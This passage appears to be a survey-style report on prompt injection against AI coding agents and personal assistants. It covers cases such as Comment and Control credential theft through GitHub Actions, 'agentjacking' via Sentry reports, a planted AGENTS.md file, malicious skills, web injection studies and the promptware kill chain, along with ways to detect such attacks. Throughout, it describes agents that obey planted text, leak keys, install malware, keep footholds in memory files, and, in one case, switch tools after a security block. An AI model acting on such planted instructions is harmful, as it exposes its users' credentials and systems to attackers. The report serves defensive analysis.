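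The choice of model affected the results. Rehberger found Anthropic's Opus 4.6 better at catching attacks, but after some testing he could still get past it reliably. Many OpenClaw users run the thirty-minute routine on a cheaper, weaker model to save money, which makes the assistant less likely to detect an attack. When NanoClaw did not specify a model, the underlying software defaulted to a very old one, which made the attack easy. The NanoClaw result may therefore reflect that setting more than the weaknesses of current models.

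Rehberger does not report how many attempts he made or how many failed, so his observations show what can happen but not how often. They may also apply less well to a coding agent that works only when its user gives it a task. Such an agent has no thirty-minute routine to take over, and an attacker could reach it only during those tasks. Rehberger has not released Agent Commander and had no immediate plans to do so, so few others can repeat the tests.

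### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called "Comment and Control". Unlike Agent Commander, it did not need a server run by the attacker, because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen data. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, which describes successful tests on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

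All three can run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository. A project's owners might use one of these agents to review every pull request or reply to every new issue. The agent needs credentials for this, such as a key for the AI model and a token for changing the repository. It also has to read text from strangers, since anyone can usually open an issue or pull request on a public project.

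In the tests, the attacker put instructions in that text. The agent read them, ran commands that found the credentials, and published the result on GitHub as part of its usual output. With Anthropic's product, the credentials appeared as a security finding in a comment or in the job's log. Google's agent posted a complete key in a public comment. GitHub's agent put the credentials in a file in its own pull request, where the attacker could download them.

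The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically, without any action by the victim. With Copilot, someone on the project had to assign the issue to the agent, but the harmful part of the issue was invisible in GitHub's normal view. GitHub had given Copilot a filter for sensitive settings, a scanner for leaked credentials and a network firewall as extra protections, but none of them stopped the attack. A firewall is of limited use here because Copilot has to send its finished work to GitHub, which the attacker was also using.

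In Comment and Control, the text that the agent first reads contains all the instructions, so the attack is not strictly staged. It also doesn't require persistence, because an attacker can send another order by opening another issue, which starts a new job. In Recorded Future's terms, GitHub still serves as a full command channel. Malware seldom used it that way, perhaps because sending data to the site looks suspicious, but an agent that reviews code routinely posts to GitHub, so the data it steals leaves along with its legitimate work.

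The test does not show how many projects were exposed. By default, GitHub withholds credentials from jobs triggered by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository. Guan notes that some projects change this setting, but he does not estimate how many. He also gives no success rates for the three agents.

### How the companies responded

All three companies confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, but they disagreed about how serious the problem was and what to change.

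| Product | Company's assessment | Change | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | Anthropic blocked one command and expanded its security documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Accepted as a valid report | Google added protective instructions to the model's prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | At first, a known issue without significant risk; later, a known architectural limitation | GitHub said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 |

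Anthropic told Guan that its product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed his report because it could not reproduce the attack, then reopened it after he sent more evidence.

Guan considers the changes too narrow. Google's agent still had the same tools after the fix, and Anthropic blocked one command instead of limiting the agent to the few tools that a security review requires. He told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's product should still work in principle with different wording, but he was reasoning from the product's design and had not attempted a full attack after the fix.

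A finding from June 2026 supports him. Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, a related product, could also expose credentials when it processed text from strangers. As in April, Anthropic had left one route to the credentials open. The product could keep them from the commands that the agent ran, but not from the agent's tool for reading files.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the three companies had warned users by publishing a security advisory or assigning a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many organisations use CVEs to find out which programs to update, so some probably kept using older versions without knowing about the risk.

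Small differences between products can decide whether an attack of this kind works. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in similar automated jobs, tested the same planted text on three such jobs. The text obtained an access token from a job that ran Codex but failed against one that ran Claude. It could not have worked against the Gemini job, whatever the model did, because that job was configured not to save the token to disk. The Codex result comes from a single confirmed run, so it does not establish that Codex is generally easier to attack than Claude.

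### Instructions that arrive while the agent works

In June 2026, the company Tenet Security disclosed an attack it called "agentjacking", which used a different trusted service (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). The attack targeted coding agents that read error reports from Sentry, a service that collects details of faults in running software. Applications send these reports using a public credential, and an attacker can use the same credential to submit a false report containing instructions.

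The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI 程式開發工具 Claude Code 遭「代理劫持」 數千企業資料恐外洩* (2026) that Claude Code, Cursor and Codex treated the instructions as trusted diagnostic output and carried them out. In controlled tests on more than 100 targets, the attack succeeded 85% of the time. Tenet also identified 2,388 organisations whose Sentry credentials were publicly exposed. These organisations are only possible targets, because the attack also requires a coding agent that is connected to Sentry and can run commands. Sentry conceded that the weakness was technically impossible to defend against.

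The false report stays on a remote service until the agent retrieves it, much like the later stage of a staged attack. But the agent goes there because the developer asks it to look into an error, not because planted text sends it, so a defender who searched the project's files for suspicious links would find none.

*CARI* (October 2026), a study of injection into coding agents' work, notes that earlier attacks mostly relied on text planted before the agent started, for example in project issues, tool descriptions or reusable skills. More recent attacks deliver instructions in the replies the agent receives from its tools. In one study that *CARI* cites, a malicious tool's description led the agent to choose the tool, and the tool's replies then supplied further instructions.

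A malicious tool with a harmless description comes closest to fetched instructions in a coding agent. The agent reads the description first, and the attacker can write each reply after the agent has made its request. With a published web page, the attacker has to write the text in advance and hope that it suits whatever the agent is doing. But the attacker first has to get the malicious tool connected to the agent, which is harder than posting a comment on GitHub.

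## Have such attacks been seen in real use?

Attackers have planted text for AI systems on live websites, in software packages and on at least one computer belonging to a company's customer. In a few reported cases, a coding agent followed such text or brought in malware. None of these reports describes an attacker who kept sending new instructions through a coding agent's model, as Rehberger did with personal assistants.

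How much a case proves depends on how far the attack got. The evidence may show up to four things: planted text existed outside a laboratory, an agent obeyed it, the agent then fetched a later stage, and the attacker gained a continuing channel. Many reports establish only the first. For example, a web page that tells AI systems to delete a database may be a serious attempt or a joke, and perhaps no agent ever read it.

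### The file in the Downloads folder

The most detailed report of a planted file reaching a coding agent is *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026 by Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents. It describes an alert from a customer's computer, where the company's software had stopped a coding agent as it tried to install function-color, an npm package that other researchers had already identified as malicious. Forever Security traced the instruction to install it to a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, but nobody knew how the file had got there. AGENTS.md is a common name for the instruction file that a coding agent reads when it starts work in a folder.

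The file was written for Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the harmful part near the end. According to David, the function-color package was only a wrapper around a downloader, and both belonged to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers. The attacker needed the model only to start installing the package, because all the later stages were fetched code. But the planted file relied on a tool that exists only on macOS, so it is unclear how much harm the package would have done on the customer's machine.

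The agent obeyed the file and tried to install the package. The monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran, so the attacker gained no channel.

Forever Security then tested the file in an isolated virtual machine. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The rate is still notable because a real attacker wrote the text. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. The file also made Codex change settings for the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again in later sessions, whichever project the user opened.

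The company's figure for Claude Code comes from a different attack. The researchers wrote their own instruction file asking Claude Code to send its traffic through their server, and the agent complied about half the time. When it did, the server received the user's login token. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* adds that the server could answer in place of Anthropic's model and send the agent commands to run. That amounts to a command channel into a coding agent, although the attacker's server replaces the model instead of influencing it. This is a laboratory result, and the file on the customer's computer was not built for this attack.

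Forever Security also found that about half of its customers had started agents in the Downloads folder, and it counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that began there. Neither figure measures how many people did this, because one person could account for many sessions.

A web page can save a file in the folder without a click. Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default and show only a notification, while Brave asks the user first. Forever Security demonstrated this with its own page. The method could explain what happened to the customer, but this has not been confirmed. The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Both developers advise users to start agents in a project's own folder.

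All the evidence about the original incident comes from Forever Security. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the company's post is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

### Planted text on the live web

Several groups have searched websites for text aimed at AI systems. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve numbered cases and 22 techniques that attackers used to build and hide the text. The team found them in its own web monitoring data. Among other things, the attackers wanted AI systems to recommend a fake betting site, praise a spa, approve a job candidate or repeat one word millions of times.

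None of the twelve cases specifically targeted coding agents, and none led an agent to a later stage of code or instructions. Four tried to send the agent to a payment or subscription page, but the payment itself was the goal. In one of these four, the planted text was in a script that the web page loaded separately. Browsers fetch such scripts automatically, so the attack did not need to direct the agent to the script. Two other cases contained instructions to destroy data, which would be most dangerous if given to an agent with terminal access.

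Unit 42 had no evidence that the attacks worked. It highlights a thirteenth case, a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an automated ad reviewer. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world example of its kind, but knew of no confirmed success against a reviewing system in use.

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed planted text on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instances.

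In the Common Crawl data, about 81% of this text came from site operators rather than outside attackers, and much of it was meant to keep automated systems from copying content or to expose them as bots. Only 13 of all the instances were attempts to steal data, and 157 were attempts to make an AI system run a command. Another 598 were traps meant to make an AI system contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. These traps resemble the start of a staged attack, but their purpose was to identify bots. The researchers sorted the intended targets into data scrapers, search engines, customer support systems, hiring systems and general task agents, with no category for coding agents.

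Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the planted instructions. They took 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages in four different formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the instructions in 81 trials (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the results are weak evidence of what a coding agent would do with the same pages.

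Google searched the same archive and published similar results in April 2026. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to win better treatment in AI search, or requests that AI systems stay away. One page was designed to lure AI readers to a second page that streamed endless text. This is the closest thing to a staged payload in the web studies, although its author probably wanted only to waste a scraper's time. The number of malicious injections Google detected rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not estimate how common they were, as Khodayari and colleagues note, so the increase may represent a small number of pages. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten examples from live sites, including attempts to destroy data and steal access keys.

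These searches are poorly suited to finding staged attacks. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all began by looking for familiar phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, but the first part of a staged attack may contain no such phrase. The project notes in the 0DIN demonstration described a normal setup, and the file in the Downloads folder looked like a style guide for engineers. A site can also show its planted text only to AI agents, so the public archive would hold a harmless version. Coding agents also read packages, repositories and error reports, as well as ordinary web pages.

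### Malicious repositories and packages

Cases from software development are fewer but come closer to a complete attack. *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It* gives a second-hand account of an incident that the security company Field Effect detected on 23 April. A developer had copied a repository that looked legitimate. Its configuration led a Cursor session running Claude Code to download and run AMOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords. If the account is accurate, the attacker got a coding agent to fetch a later stage and stole credentials less than two minutes after the first malicious download.

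The account does not make clear how much the model contributed to the attack. Google distinguishes between project files that trigger commands during normal work, such as when someone opens the project, and instruction files that shape how an agent behaves. Only instruction files involve prompt injection. If a setting in the repository started the download automatically, the agent's software carried out the attack without the model misreading anything.

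A victim's own account is rarer still. CodingEagles' *Post-mortem* (June 2026) described how a malicious npm package used prompt injection to take over CodingEagles' coding agent and spread harmful code across at least eight projects. The planted text arrived with the package, so the agent spread an attack that had already got in. Ordinary malware can also copy itself between projects, but a coding agent's changes are harder to notice because it is expected to edit those projects.

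In another campaign, the attackers may not have given the agent any orders. VPNCentral's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* reports that the security company ReversingLabs discovered malicious packages that looked useful to cryptocurrency developers and coding agents. Each one depended on a second package containing the malicious code, which npm installed automatically. On 28 February 2026, a change co-authored by Claude Opus brought the malware into a cryptocurrency trading project.

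The co-author label shows that Claude helped make the change, but not who chose the package. The developer may have asked for it by name. Even if Claude chose it for its attractive description, such a description is closer to false advertising than to prompt injection, and it can mislead people too. The case does show that two-part delivery worked in a real project with an agent's help.

### Attacks that look similar

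Reports about "attacks on coding agents" also cover incidents without any planted text, such as the Nx incident of 2025. Snyk explains that attackers had compromised packages of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Once installed, the malware in these packages started whichever coding agents it found on the computer, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and had them search for sensitive files. The malware already had the user's access and could instruct the agents directly, so the attackers did not need to hide instructions in material the agents were reading.

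The Miasma worm is harder to classify. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 it spread through 57 malicious npm packages and simultaneously targeted coding agents through GitHub repositories. Tenable describes an attack that put its payload in coding agents' configuration files. The attacker apparently chose these files because they could run automatically with high privileges. Such an attack depends on how the agent starts up and can succeed without the model reading any text.

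Attackers can also alter the agent's software. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. This was an ordinary supply-chain attack, although the product was a coding agent.

Official warnings in late 2026 were about attackers who use AI agents to break into other people's systems. Those agents work for the attacker from the start, so the warnings are not evidence that attackers are hijacking their victims' agents.

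### Malicious skills

ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* reports that attackers are already using skills to make agents do harmful things. A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent how to do a particular task. ThreatDown describes it as a folder with an instruction file and, optionally, programs for the agent to run. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025, and most leading coding agents now support it.

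Attackers have used ClawHub, a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, for staged attacks. They put harmful instructions in the skills' documentation, and the malware these led to copied files to a control server. Skills suit staged attacks because users install them for the agent to follow, so the attacker does not have to make the model mistake data for instructions. A legitimate skill may also tell the agent to install other software, so a request to download something is not suspicious in itself.

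The CyberSec Guru's *Claude-Provided Malware Link Leads to Hack* describes a person who reportedly followed a malware link from Claude. An investigation then reportedly found a poisoned skill file. The evidence for this case is thin, but if the account is accurate, the agent passed the later stage to its user instead of fetching it, so any check on the agent's own downloads would have found nothing.

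An audit of a skill registry can count the harmful skills it offers, but investigators would need records from users' computers to learn how many agents loaded one and obeyed it.

### How far each attack got

| Case | Planted text found? | Did an agent obey? | Later stage fetched? | Continuing channel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forever Security: Downloads folder | Yes | Yes, it tried to install the package | No, monitoring blocked it | No |
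| Field Effect: AMOS Stealer | Probably, in a repository's configuration | Yes, by a second-hand account | Yes, and it ran | None reported |
| CodingEagles: npm package | Yes | Yes, by the victim's account | Unclear | Unclear |
| PromptMink | Only a misleading package | Claude helped to add it | Yes | Possible through the malware, not the model |
| The CyberSec Guru: skill file | Reportedly | Reportedly | By the user, not the agent | Unclear |
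| Unit 42: twelve web cases | Yes | No evidence | No | No |

The agent's work brought in a later stage in two cases, and both times that stage was code. None of the cases involves a coding agent that fetched further instructions in plain language and carried them out.

### Which attacks get reported

Security companies mostly report what their products can detect. Forever Security noticed the file in the Downloads folder because it led to a package already on record as malicious. If the file had led to a new package or a web page of instructions instead, it might not have set off an alert. Field Effect found its case through a monitoring service it sells. An attack on a developer working alone, without such a service, is much less likely to be counted.

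Successful attacks may be the hardest to count. A victim who learns that someone has used a stolen password may have no reason to connect it with a coding task from weeks before. The agent's record of that session, if it still exists, could contain the evidence, but by the time anyone reads it, the attacker may have changed or deleted the remote page.

Commercial interest can also make the threat look larger than it is, because companies that sell protection gain from alarming reports. The phrase "in the wild" can describe a prank on a personal website as well as a theft, and Google found that many of its examples were experiments by individual site owners. The published cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks happen or what share succeed.

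Known cases probably overrepresent attacks that fetch code compared with those that fetch instructions. Malware leaves files that investigators can find and trace to other victims. An agent that follows fetched instructions may leave only its usual tool calls and a visit to a web page. The lack of known attacks of this kind on coding agents is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

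## How far does the comparison with malware hold?

Nobody has documented a real attack that steers a coding agent through fetched instructions, so defenders preparing for one must rely partly on what they know about older threats. Brodt and colleagues argue that malware is the right model. They published a five-stage version of the argument in January 2026 and expanded it to seven stages in February.

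### The seven stages of promptware

Brodt and colleagues define promptware as any input given to an application built on a language model in order to exploit the model and cause malicious activity with the application's permissions. The input can be text, an image or audio. The definition does not require a program to run on the victim's computer.

The stages follow the Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe conventional intrusions. Blocking any necessary stage stops the attack. Brodt and colleagues applied their version to 36 studies and incidents, and the last column below shows how many they marked as reaching each stage.

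| Stage | What happens in an AI application | Number out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted instructions reach the model through prompt injection | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker gets the model past its safety training or other restrictions, known as jailbreaking | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model works out which files, tools and services it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive in memory or in stored material that the application reads again | 17 |
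| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new orders | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications, users or devices | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

Some of these stages differ from the malware stages of the same name. An intruder usually studies a target before breaking in, but promptware does so afterwards and relies on the model's reasoning. Persistence depends on where the text is stored. Text in an email assistant's long-term memory is reread every time, but a planted email is reread only when it seems relevant to the user's request, and newer messages gradually displace it.

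A command channel requires persistence and an application that fetches untrusted data. A coding agent with web access already fetches such data, so the attacker mainly has to establish persistence. Brodt and colleagues treat the command channel as optional because an attack with a fixed goal can succeed without one.

Brodt and colleagues apply the stages to a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant. Researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. The assistant read the title when the user asked about upcoming meetings, and later opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. Brodt and colleagues count five stages in this attack: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence (the invitation stayed in the calendar), lateral movement (from the assistant to Zoom) and the spying itself. The attack involved no reconnaissance and no command channel.

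### What the survey shows

The survey covers attacks from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the 3 attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 on. That makes 22 in total, although the abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction at least 15, which appears to be the figure for the last period alone. No attack had more than five stages.

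In an essay for Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues compare these attacks to malware campaigns such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and NotPetya, which disabled companies' computers around the world. The survey supports a similarity in structure, but the attacks it covers did far less damage. Most entries are demonstrations by researchers. The first real financial loss in the survey came in November 2024, when someone persuaded the AI agent Freysa to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

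The four-stage threshold is also easier to meet than it sounds. Every attack in the survey has initial access and a result, and all but three have privilege escalation, so most attacks need only one more stage, and a planted email that stays in an inbox counts as one. The rise over time partly reflects changes in the products, since researchers could poison long-term memory only after chatbots gained that feature.

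Coding assistants account for seven of the 21 most recent entries, more than any other category. Only one of the seven reached five stages, beginning with a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking software tasks, and ending with Cursor leaking credentials. A separate demonstration, which Brodt and colleagues classify as a worm, spread between coding assistants through Git repositories.

Only two entries in the survey, the ChatGPT memory attack and Reprompt, have a command channel that runs through the model. The survey therefore provides good evidence that prompt injection can start a multi-stage attack, but much less evidence that an attacker can run a whole campaign through the model.

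### Why the comparison with SQL injection failed

The earlier comparison with SQL injection shows how an analogy can mislead defenders. David C warned that people who know SQL injection may expect prompt injection to have an equally complete fix. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults that have made it rare on websites. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, with no reliable fix to end it.

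Brodt and colleagues cite the agency's warning as a reason to find a better framework. In December 2025, David C suggested treating the model as a confusable deputy, so the warning does not endorse their framework. He was not objecting to it either, because they published it a month later.

An analogy can be useful for describing attacks even when it is a poor guide to preventing them, according to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026). The paper divides a prompt injection into seven components and borrows several from conventional attacks. For example, the harmless-looking text around the instructions corresponds to a dropper, and the techniques that hide the instructions correspond to the tools that disguise malware. Shared labels help analysts recognise two attacks as related even if they have no words in common. McHugh does not offer the labels as a guide to building safeguards,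 and defenders could likewise use the malware comparison only for description.

### Objections to the malware comparison

The security company Kodem makes the most direct criticism in *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), its review of the five-stage version. Kodem agrees that prompt injection is only the entry point, but objects that the malware framing draws attention to the model's behaviour and away from the design of the system around it.

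The disagreement is clearest over privilege escalation. Brodt and colleagues treat the model's trained refusals as the boundary an attacker must cross. Kodem argues that the real boundary consists of the tools the model may use, the checks the surrounding software makes and the actions a person must approve. Many serious failures need no jailbreak, because the agent already has permission to do what the attacker wants.

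McHugh's analysis supports Kodem here. McHugh separates getting past a model's refusals from misusing permissions that an agent already holds. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, mainly involved misuse of permissions, since it leaked data that Copilot could already read. Brodt and colleagues still record privilege escalation for EchoLeak because Copilot automatically mixed the attacker's email with the user's data. If the category is that broad, it does little to identify which protection failed.

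Kodem also asks whether two analysts would assign the same stages to the same incident. EchoLeak gives reason to doubt that they would, as does Reprompt's session-long foothold, which Brodt and colleagues count as persistence. Kodem adds that some of the evidence comes from news stories and blog posts, and that a security framework should indicate how strong each source is.

Kodem's objections to the word "malware" are less conclusive. It points out that promptware has no executable program, that its persistence is often a matter of chance, that it spreads through people's workflows and that permissions limit the harm. This describes fetched instructions fairly well, but not fetched code, where the attack ends with an ordinary program. Plain-language text can also replicate. In 2024, researchers built a worm whose text made email assistants copy it into outgoing messages, although each copy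 had to wait until a user asked for help with an email.

Brodt and colleagues addressed some of these points in their February revision. They had called promptware "a distinct class of malware" and now called it a new class of "malware execution mechanism", a claim that is easier to defend because it describes how an attack runs. They also made reconnaissance and command-and-control separate stages. Kodem had asked for a reconnaissance stage, but it meant the attacker's choice of target beforehand, which the new stage does not cover.

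In practice, the two sides recommend much the same thing. Both assume that some injections will succeed and want to limit what happens next. David C likewise advises developers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Kodem's remaining complaint is that a team taking the kill chain literally may spend its effort on jailbreaks and leave an agent with too many permissions. That is a reasonable concern for coding agents, which can run commands without any jailbreak. Kodem has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells software that enforces limits on what agents can do.

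### Other ways to describe the attacks

OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection with social engineering, the manipulation of people into doing something unsafe. According to its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. A planted instruction may therefore look like a sensible request instead of an obvious attempt to override the user. But this comparison is misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. One difference is that people vary in what they fall for, whereas thousands of users may run the same model, so wording that works on one user's agent has a good chance of working on many others.

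Researchers have proposed more than a dozen classifications of prompt injection attacks, and Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found in *SoK* that these are largely incompatible. Some sort attacks by how the text arrives, others by the attacker's goal or the stage in a kill chain. Damianakis and Psounis sort them by how the text influences the model, so they would put the same wording in the same class whether it stole a file or opened a command channel. A kill chain is more useful for defending against staged payloads because the defender needs to follow the attack over time.

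### Is the 0DIN attack promptware?

The 0DIN attack, in which Claude Code ran a setup script that fetched its command from a DNS record, is hard to classify under any of these definitions. The project's notes and error message were inputs to the model, written to get the agent to act on them with the developer's permissions, so they fit the broad definition of promptware. The DNS record does not fit it, because no model received the record.

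Damianakis and Psounis define prompt injection more narrowly, requiring that the planted text make the model violate its application's rules or the user's original intent. The 0DIN attack arguably doesn't meet this definition, because Claude Code was pursuing its user's goal. Hall and Engelbrecht themselves write that Claude Code "decided to fix an error".

The attack used no jailbreak, and the remote source sent no orders in plain language, so it is best described as ordinary malware that an agent delivered. The misleading notes may count as promptware under the broad definition, but everything after the script started was malware activity.

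### The comparison part by part

The table compares conventional malware with an attack that uses fetched instructions against a coding agent. Fetched code belongs in the malware column once the agent runs it.

| | Conventional malware | Fetched instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What executes the orders | The operating system, or a malicious program running on it | The AI model, through the agent's tools |
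| How predictably | The same order usually has the same effect under the same conditions | The model may obey, refuse, misread the order or carry out only part of it |
| Form of the orders | Code, or commands that the malware's author built in | Ordinary language, which can describe a goal without the steps |
| Whose identity | Usually the infected user's account, sometimes an administrator's | The agent's, often with the user's own permissions and logins |
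| Where the foothold lives | Startup settings, scheduled tasks or altered system software | Memory, instruction files, the agent's scheduled tasks or content it will read again |
| Who can update the system | Software makers issue patches, which users or their employers install | The model's provider can retrain the model, while the agent's developer and user control its tools and settings |

As one measure of unpredictability, Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct attacks submitted to two public competitions achieved their goal. This figure includes contestants' failed experiments, so it does not show how often a finished attack works. In Forever Security's tests, Codex obeyed the planted file from the Downloads folder more than 90% of the time. These results suggest that working instructions are hard to find but can be fairly reliable once found. Conventional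 malware can also fail, for example on the wrong operating system, but its author can usually discover such problems in advance.

A hijacked agent and a malicious program often have exactly the same access, and the connection in the 0DIN attack ran under the developer's own account. The main difference is that the program acting on fetched instructions is the agent, which the user installed and authorised.

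A hijacked agent's foothold can be a few lines in the text files it loads at the start of each session. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw can edit these files themselves, as *Bad Memory* (2026) points out, so an agent that obeys an attacker once could save the instruction that misleads it next time. Ordinary programs can change the files too. *Bad Memory* describes an exploit that used a malicious npm package to alter an agent's memory files and remained effective across projects, sessions and restarts. Removing the package alone would not have ended the attack, because the foothold it planted was plain-language text in those files.

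A model's provider can respond to new attacks for all its users. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to search for weaknesses in its agent. When it finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated model to resist it. Retraining makes an attack less likely to work, whereas a software patch can remove a flaw completely. Users benefit only if their agent runs the updated model, which doesn't always happen. In Embrace The Red's tests, NanoClaw's software fell back on a very old model.

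### Which differences matter

For fetched code, most of these differences matter only until the program starts. The attacker only has to mislead the agent once, so an attack that fails against half its targets may still be worthwhile. Retraining the model could prevent the next infection but would not affect a program that is already running. The main lasting difference is that the program can hide instructions in the agent's memory, where a conventional clean-up may miss them.

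When an attack relies on fetched instructions, the model's unpredictability matters throughout, because the attack needs the model to follow each new order. If a model had a 90% chance of following each order, independent of the others, it would follow ten in a row only about 35% of the time. Real outcomes are unlikely to be independent. A model that detects one suspicious order may reject the rest, but Rehberger suspects, though he did not measure it, that an agent that keeps following malicious instructions comes to treat them as what its user wants.

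The foothold is also weaker than one made of code. Text in an application's long-term memory guarantees only that the model receives the instructions, although Brodt and colleagues say it guarantees persistence. One of Rehberger's hijacked assistants kept the injected instructions but eventually stopped following them. A provider might even end an attacker's control by changing the model, without knowing about the attack.

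## Can network traffic or behaviour on the machine reveal the attack?

Fetched code eventually runs as an ordinary program, so malware detection tools have a fair chance of catching it. Fetched instructions leave much less evidence for those tools to detect, because the coding agent itself carries them out.

### How defenders find malware on popular services

A security company cannot put Google Drive on a list of malicious addresses, so defenders learned to examine the context of a connection. Recorded Future suggests checking which program made it. An unknown program that exchanges data with Telegram in the background is worth investigating, although it is normal for a browser to open Telegram. The user's department also matters, because a programmer has good reason to connect to GitHub and a payroll clerk probably does not.

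Recorded Future recommends looking for a program that contacts a service such as Telegram and then immediately connects to a numerical internet address. Either event could be innocent on its own, but the sequence is typical of dead drops.

Network evidence has gaps, mainly because popular services encrypt their traffic. A company can decrypt and inspect its employees' traffic at its own gateway, but this raises privacy and compliance issues. Recorded Future advises combining evidence from the network, files and logs, which it calls the "triangle of detections". File scans look for patterns from known malware, and logs record events such as a new program starting. If encryption hides the traffic, a file or log entry may still expose the infection, as unusual libraries on infected machines exposed SesameOp.

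### Why coding agents trigger the same alarms

A coding agent weakens all of these clues. The developer chose to install the program that contacts GitHub, their department needs GitHub, and any software installation involves a download followed by a new process.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of data from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Coding agents and the programs they started set off rules that Sophos had written to stop intruders. Among the rules that block an action, 56.2% of hits, counted by machine, involved access to passwords and other credentials, and 28.8% involved running suspicious commands or programs. Other rules only record an event, and 34.0% of their hits fell under command and control, the category a defender would check for real command channels.

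In one case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website. Sophos blocked the download tool because intruders often misuse it. Codex then tried another tool that intruders often misuse, and Sophos blocked that too. According to Sophos, switching tools after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script. In another case, an add-on that lets Claude Code operate a browser decrypted saved browser data, as a password stealer would.

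Sophos did not identify any of its examples as an attack, though it could not establish the purpose of a script that Cursor tried to add to a computer's startup folder. Its percentages are shares of the alerts, so they do not measure how often a coding agent triggers an alert.

The security company Elastic describes a harder case, from a developer's Mac in July 2026. During a Claude Code session, commands run under the agent logged in to a web application through a temporary public address and collected spending figures from it. They also opened a tunnel that made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet, and installed startup entries to keep the tunnel open. Elastic's evidence fits both an intruder trying to keep access to the machine and a developer who wanted to use a private dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic advises analysts to reconstruct the whole session instead of judging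 single events, and to record both explanations if the evidence supports them.

### What remains visible with fetched code

Once an agent has started a malicious program, defenders can look for a new process or connection soon after the fetch. In the 0DIN demonstration, the command from the DNS record never entered Claude Code's context. But the operating system ran it, so monitoring software on the machine could have recorded the command and the connection it opened.

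Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) recommends distinguishing malicious activity from normal work by combining several facts about a new process, including which program started it, where its file is stored, which folder it runs in and when it started. Agents start Git and other tools constantly, so alerting on any one of these facts alone would produce many false alarms. Datadog also showed that some projects can run code as soon as the user trusts the folder. A process that starts before the user's first request deserves extra attention, since no request can explain it.

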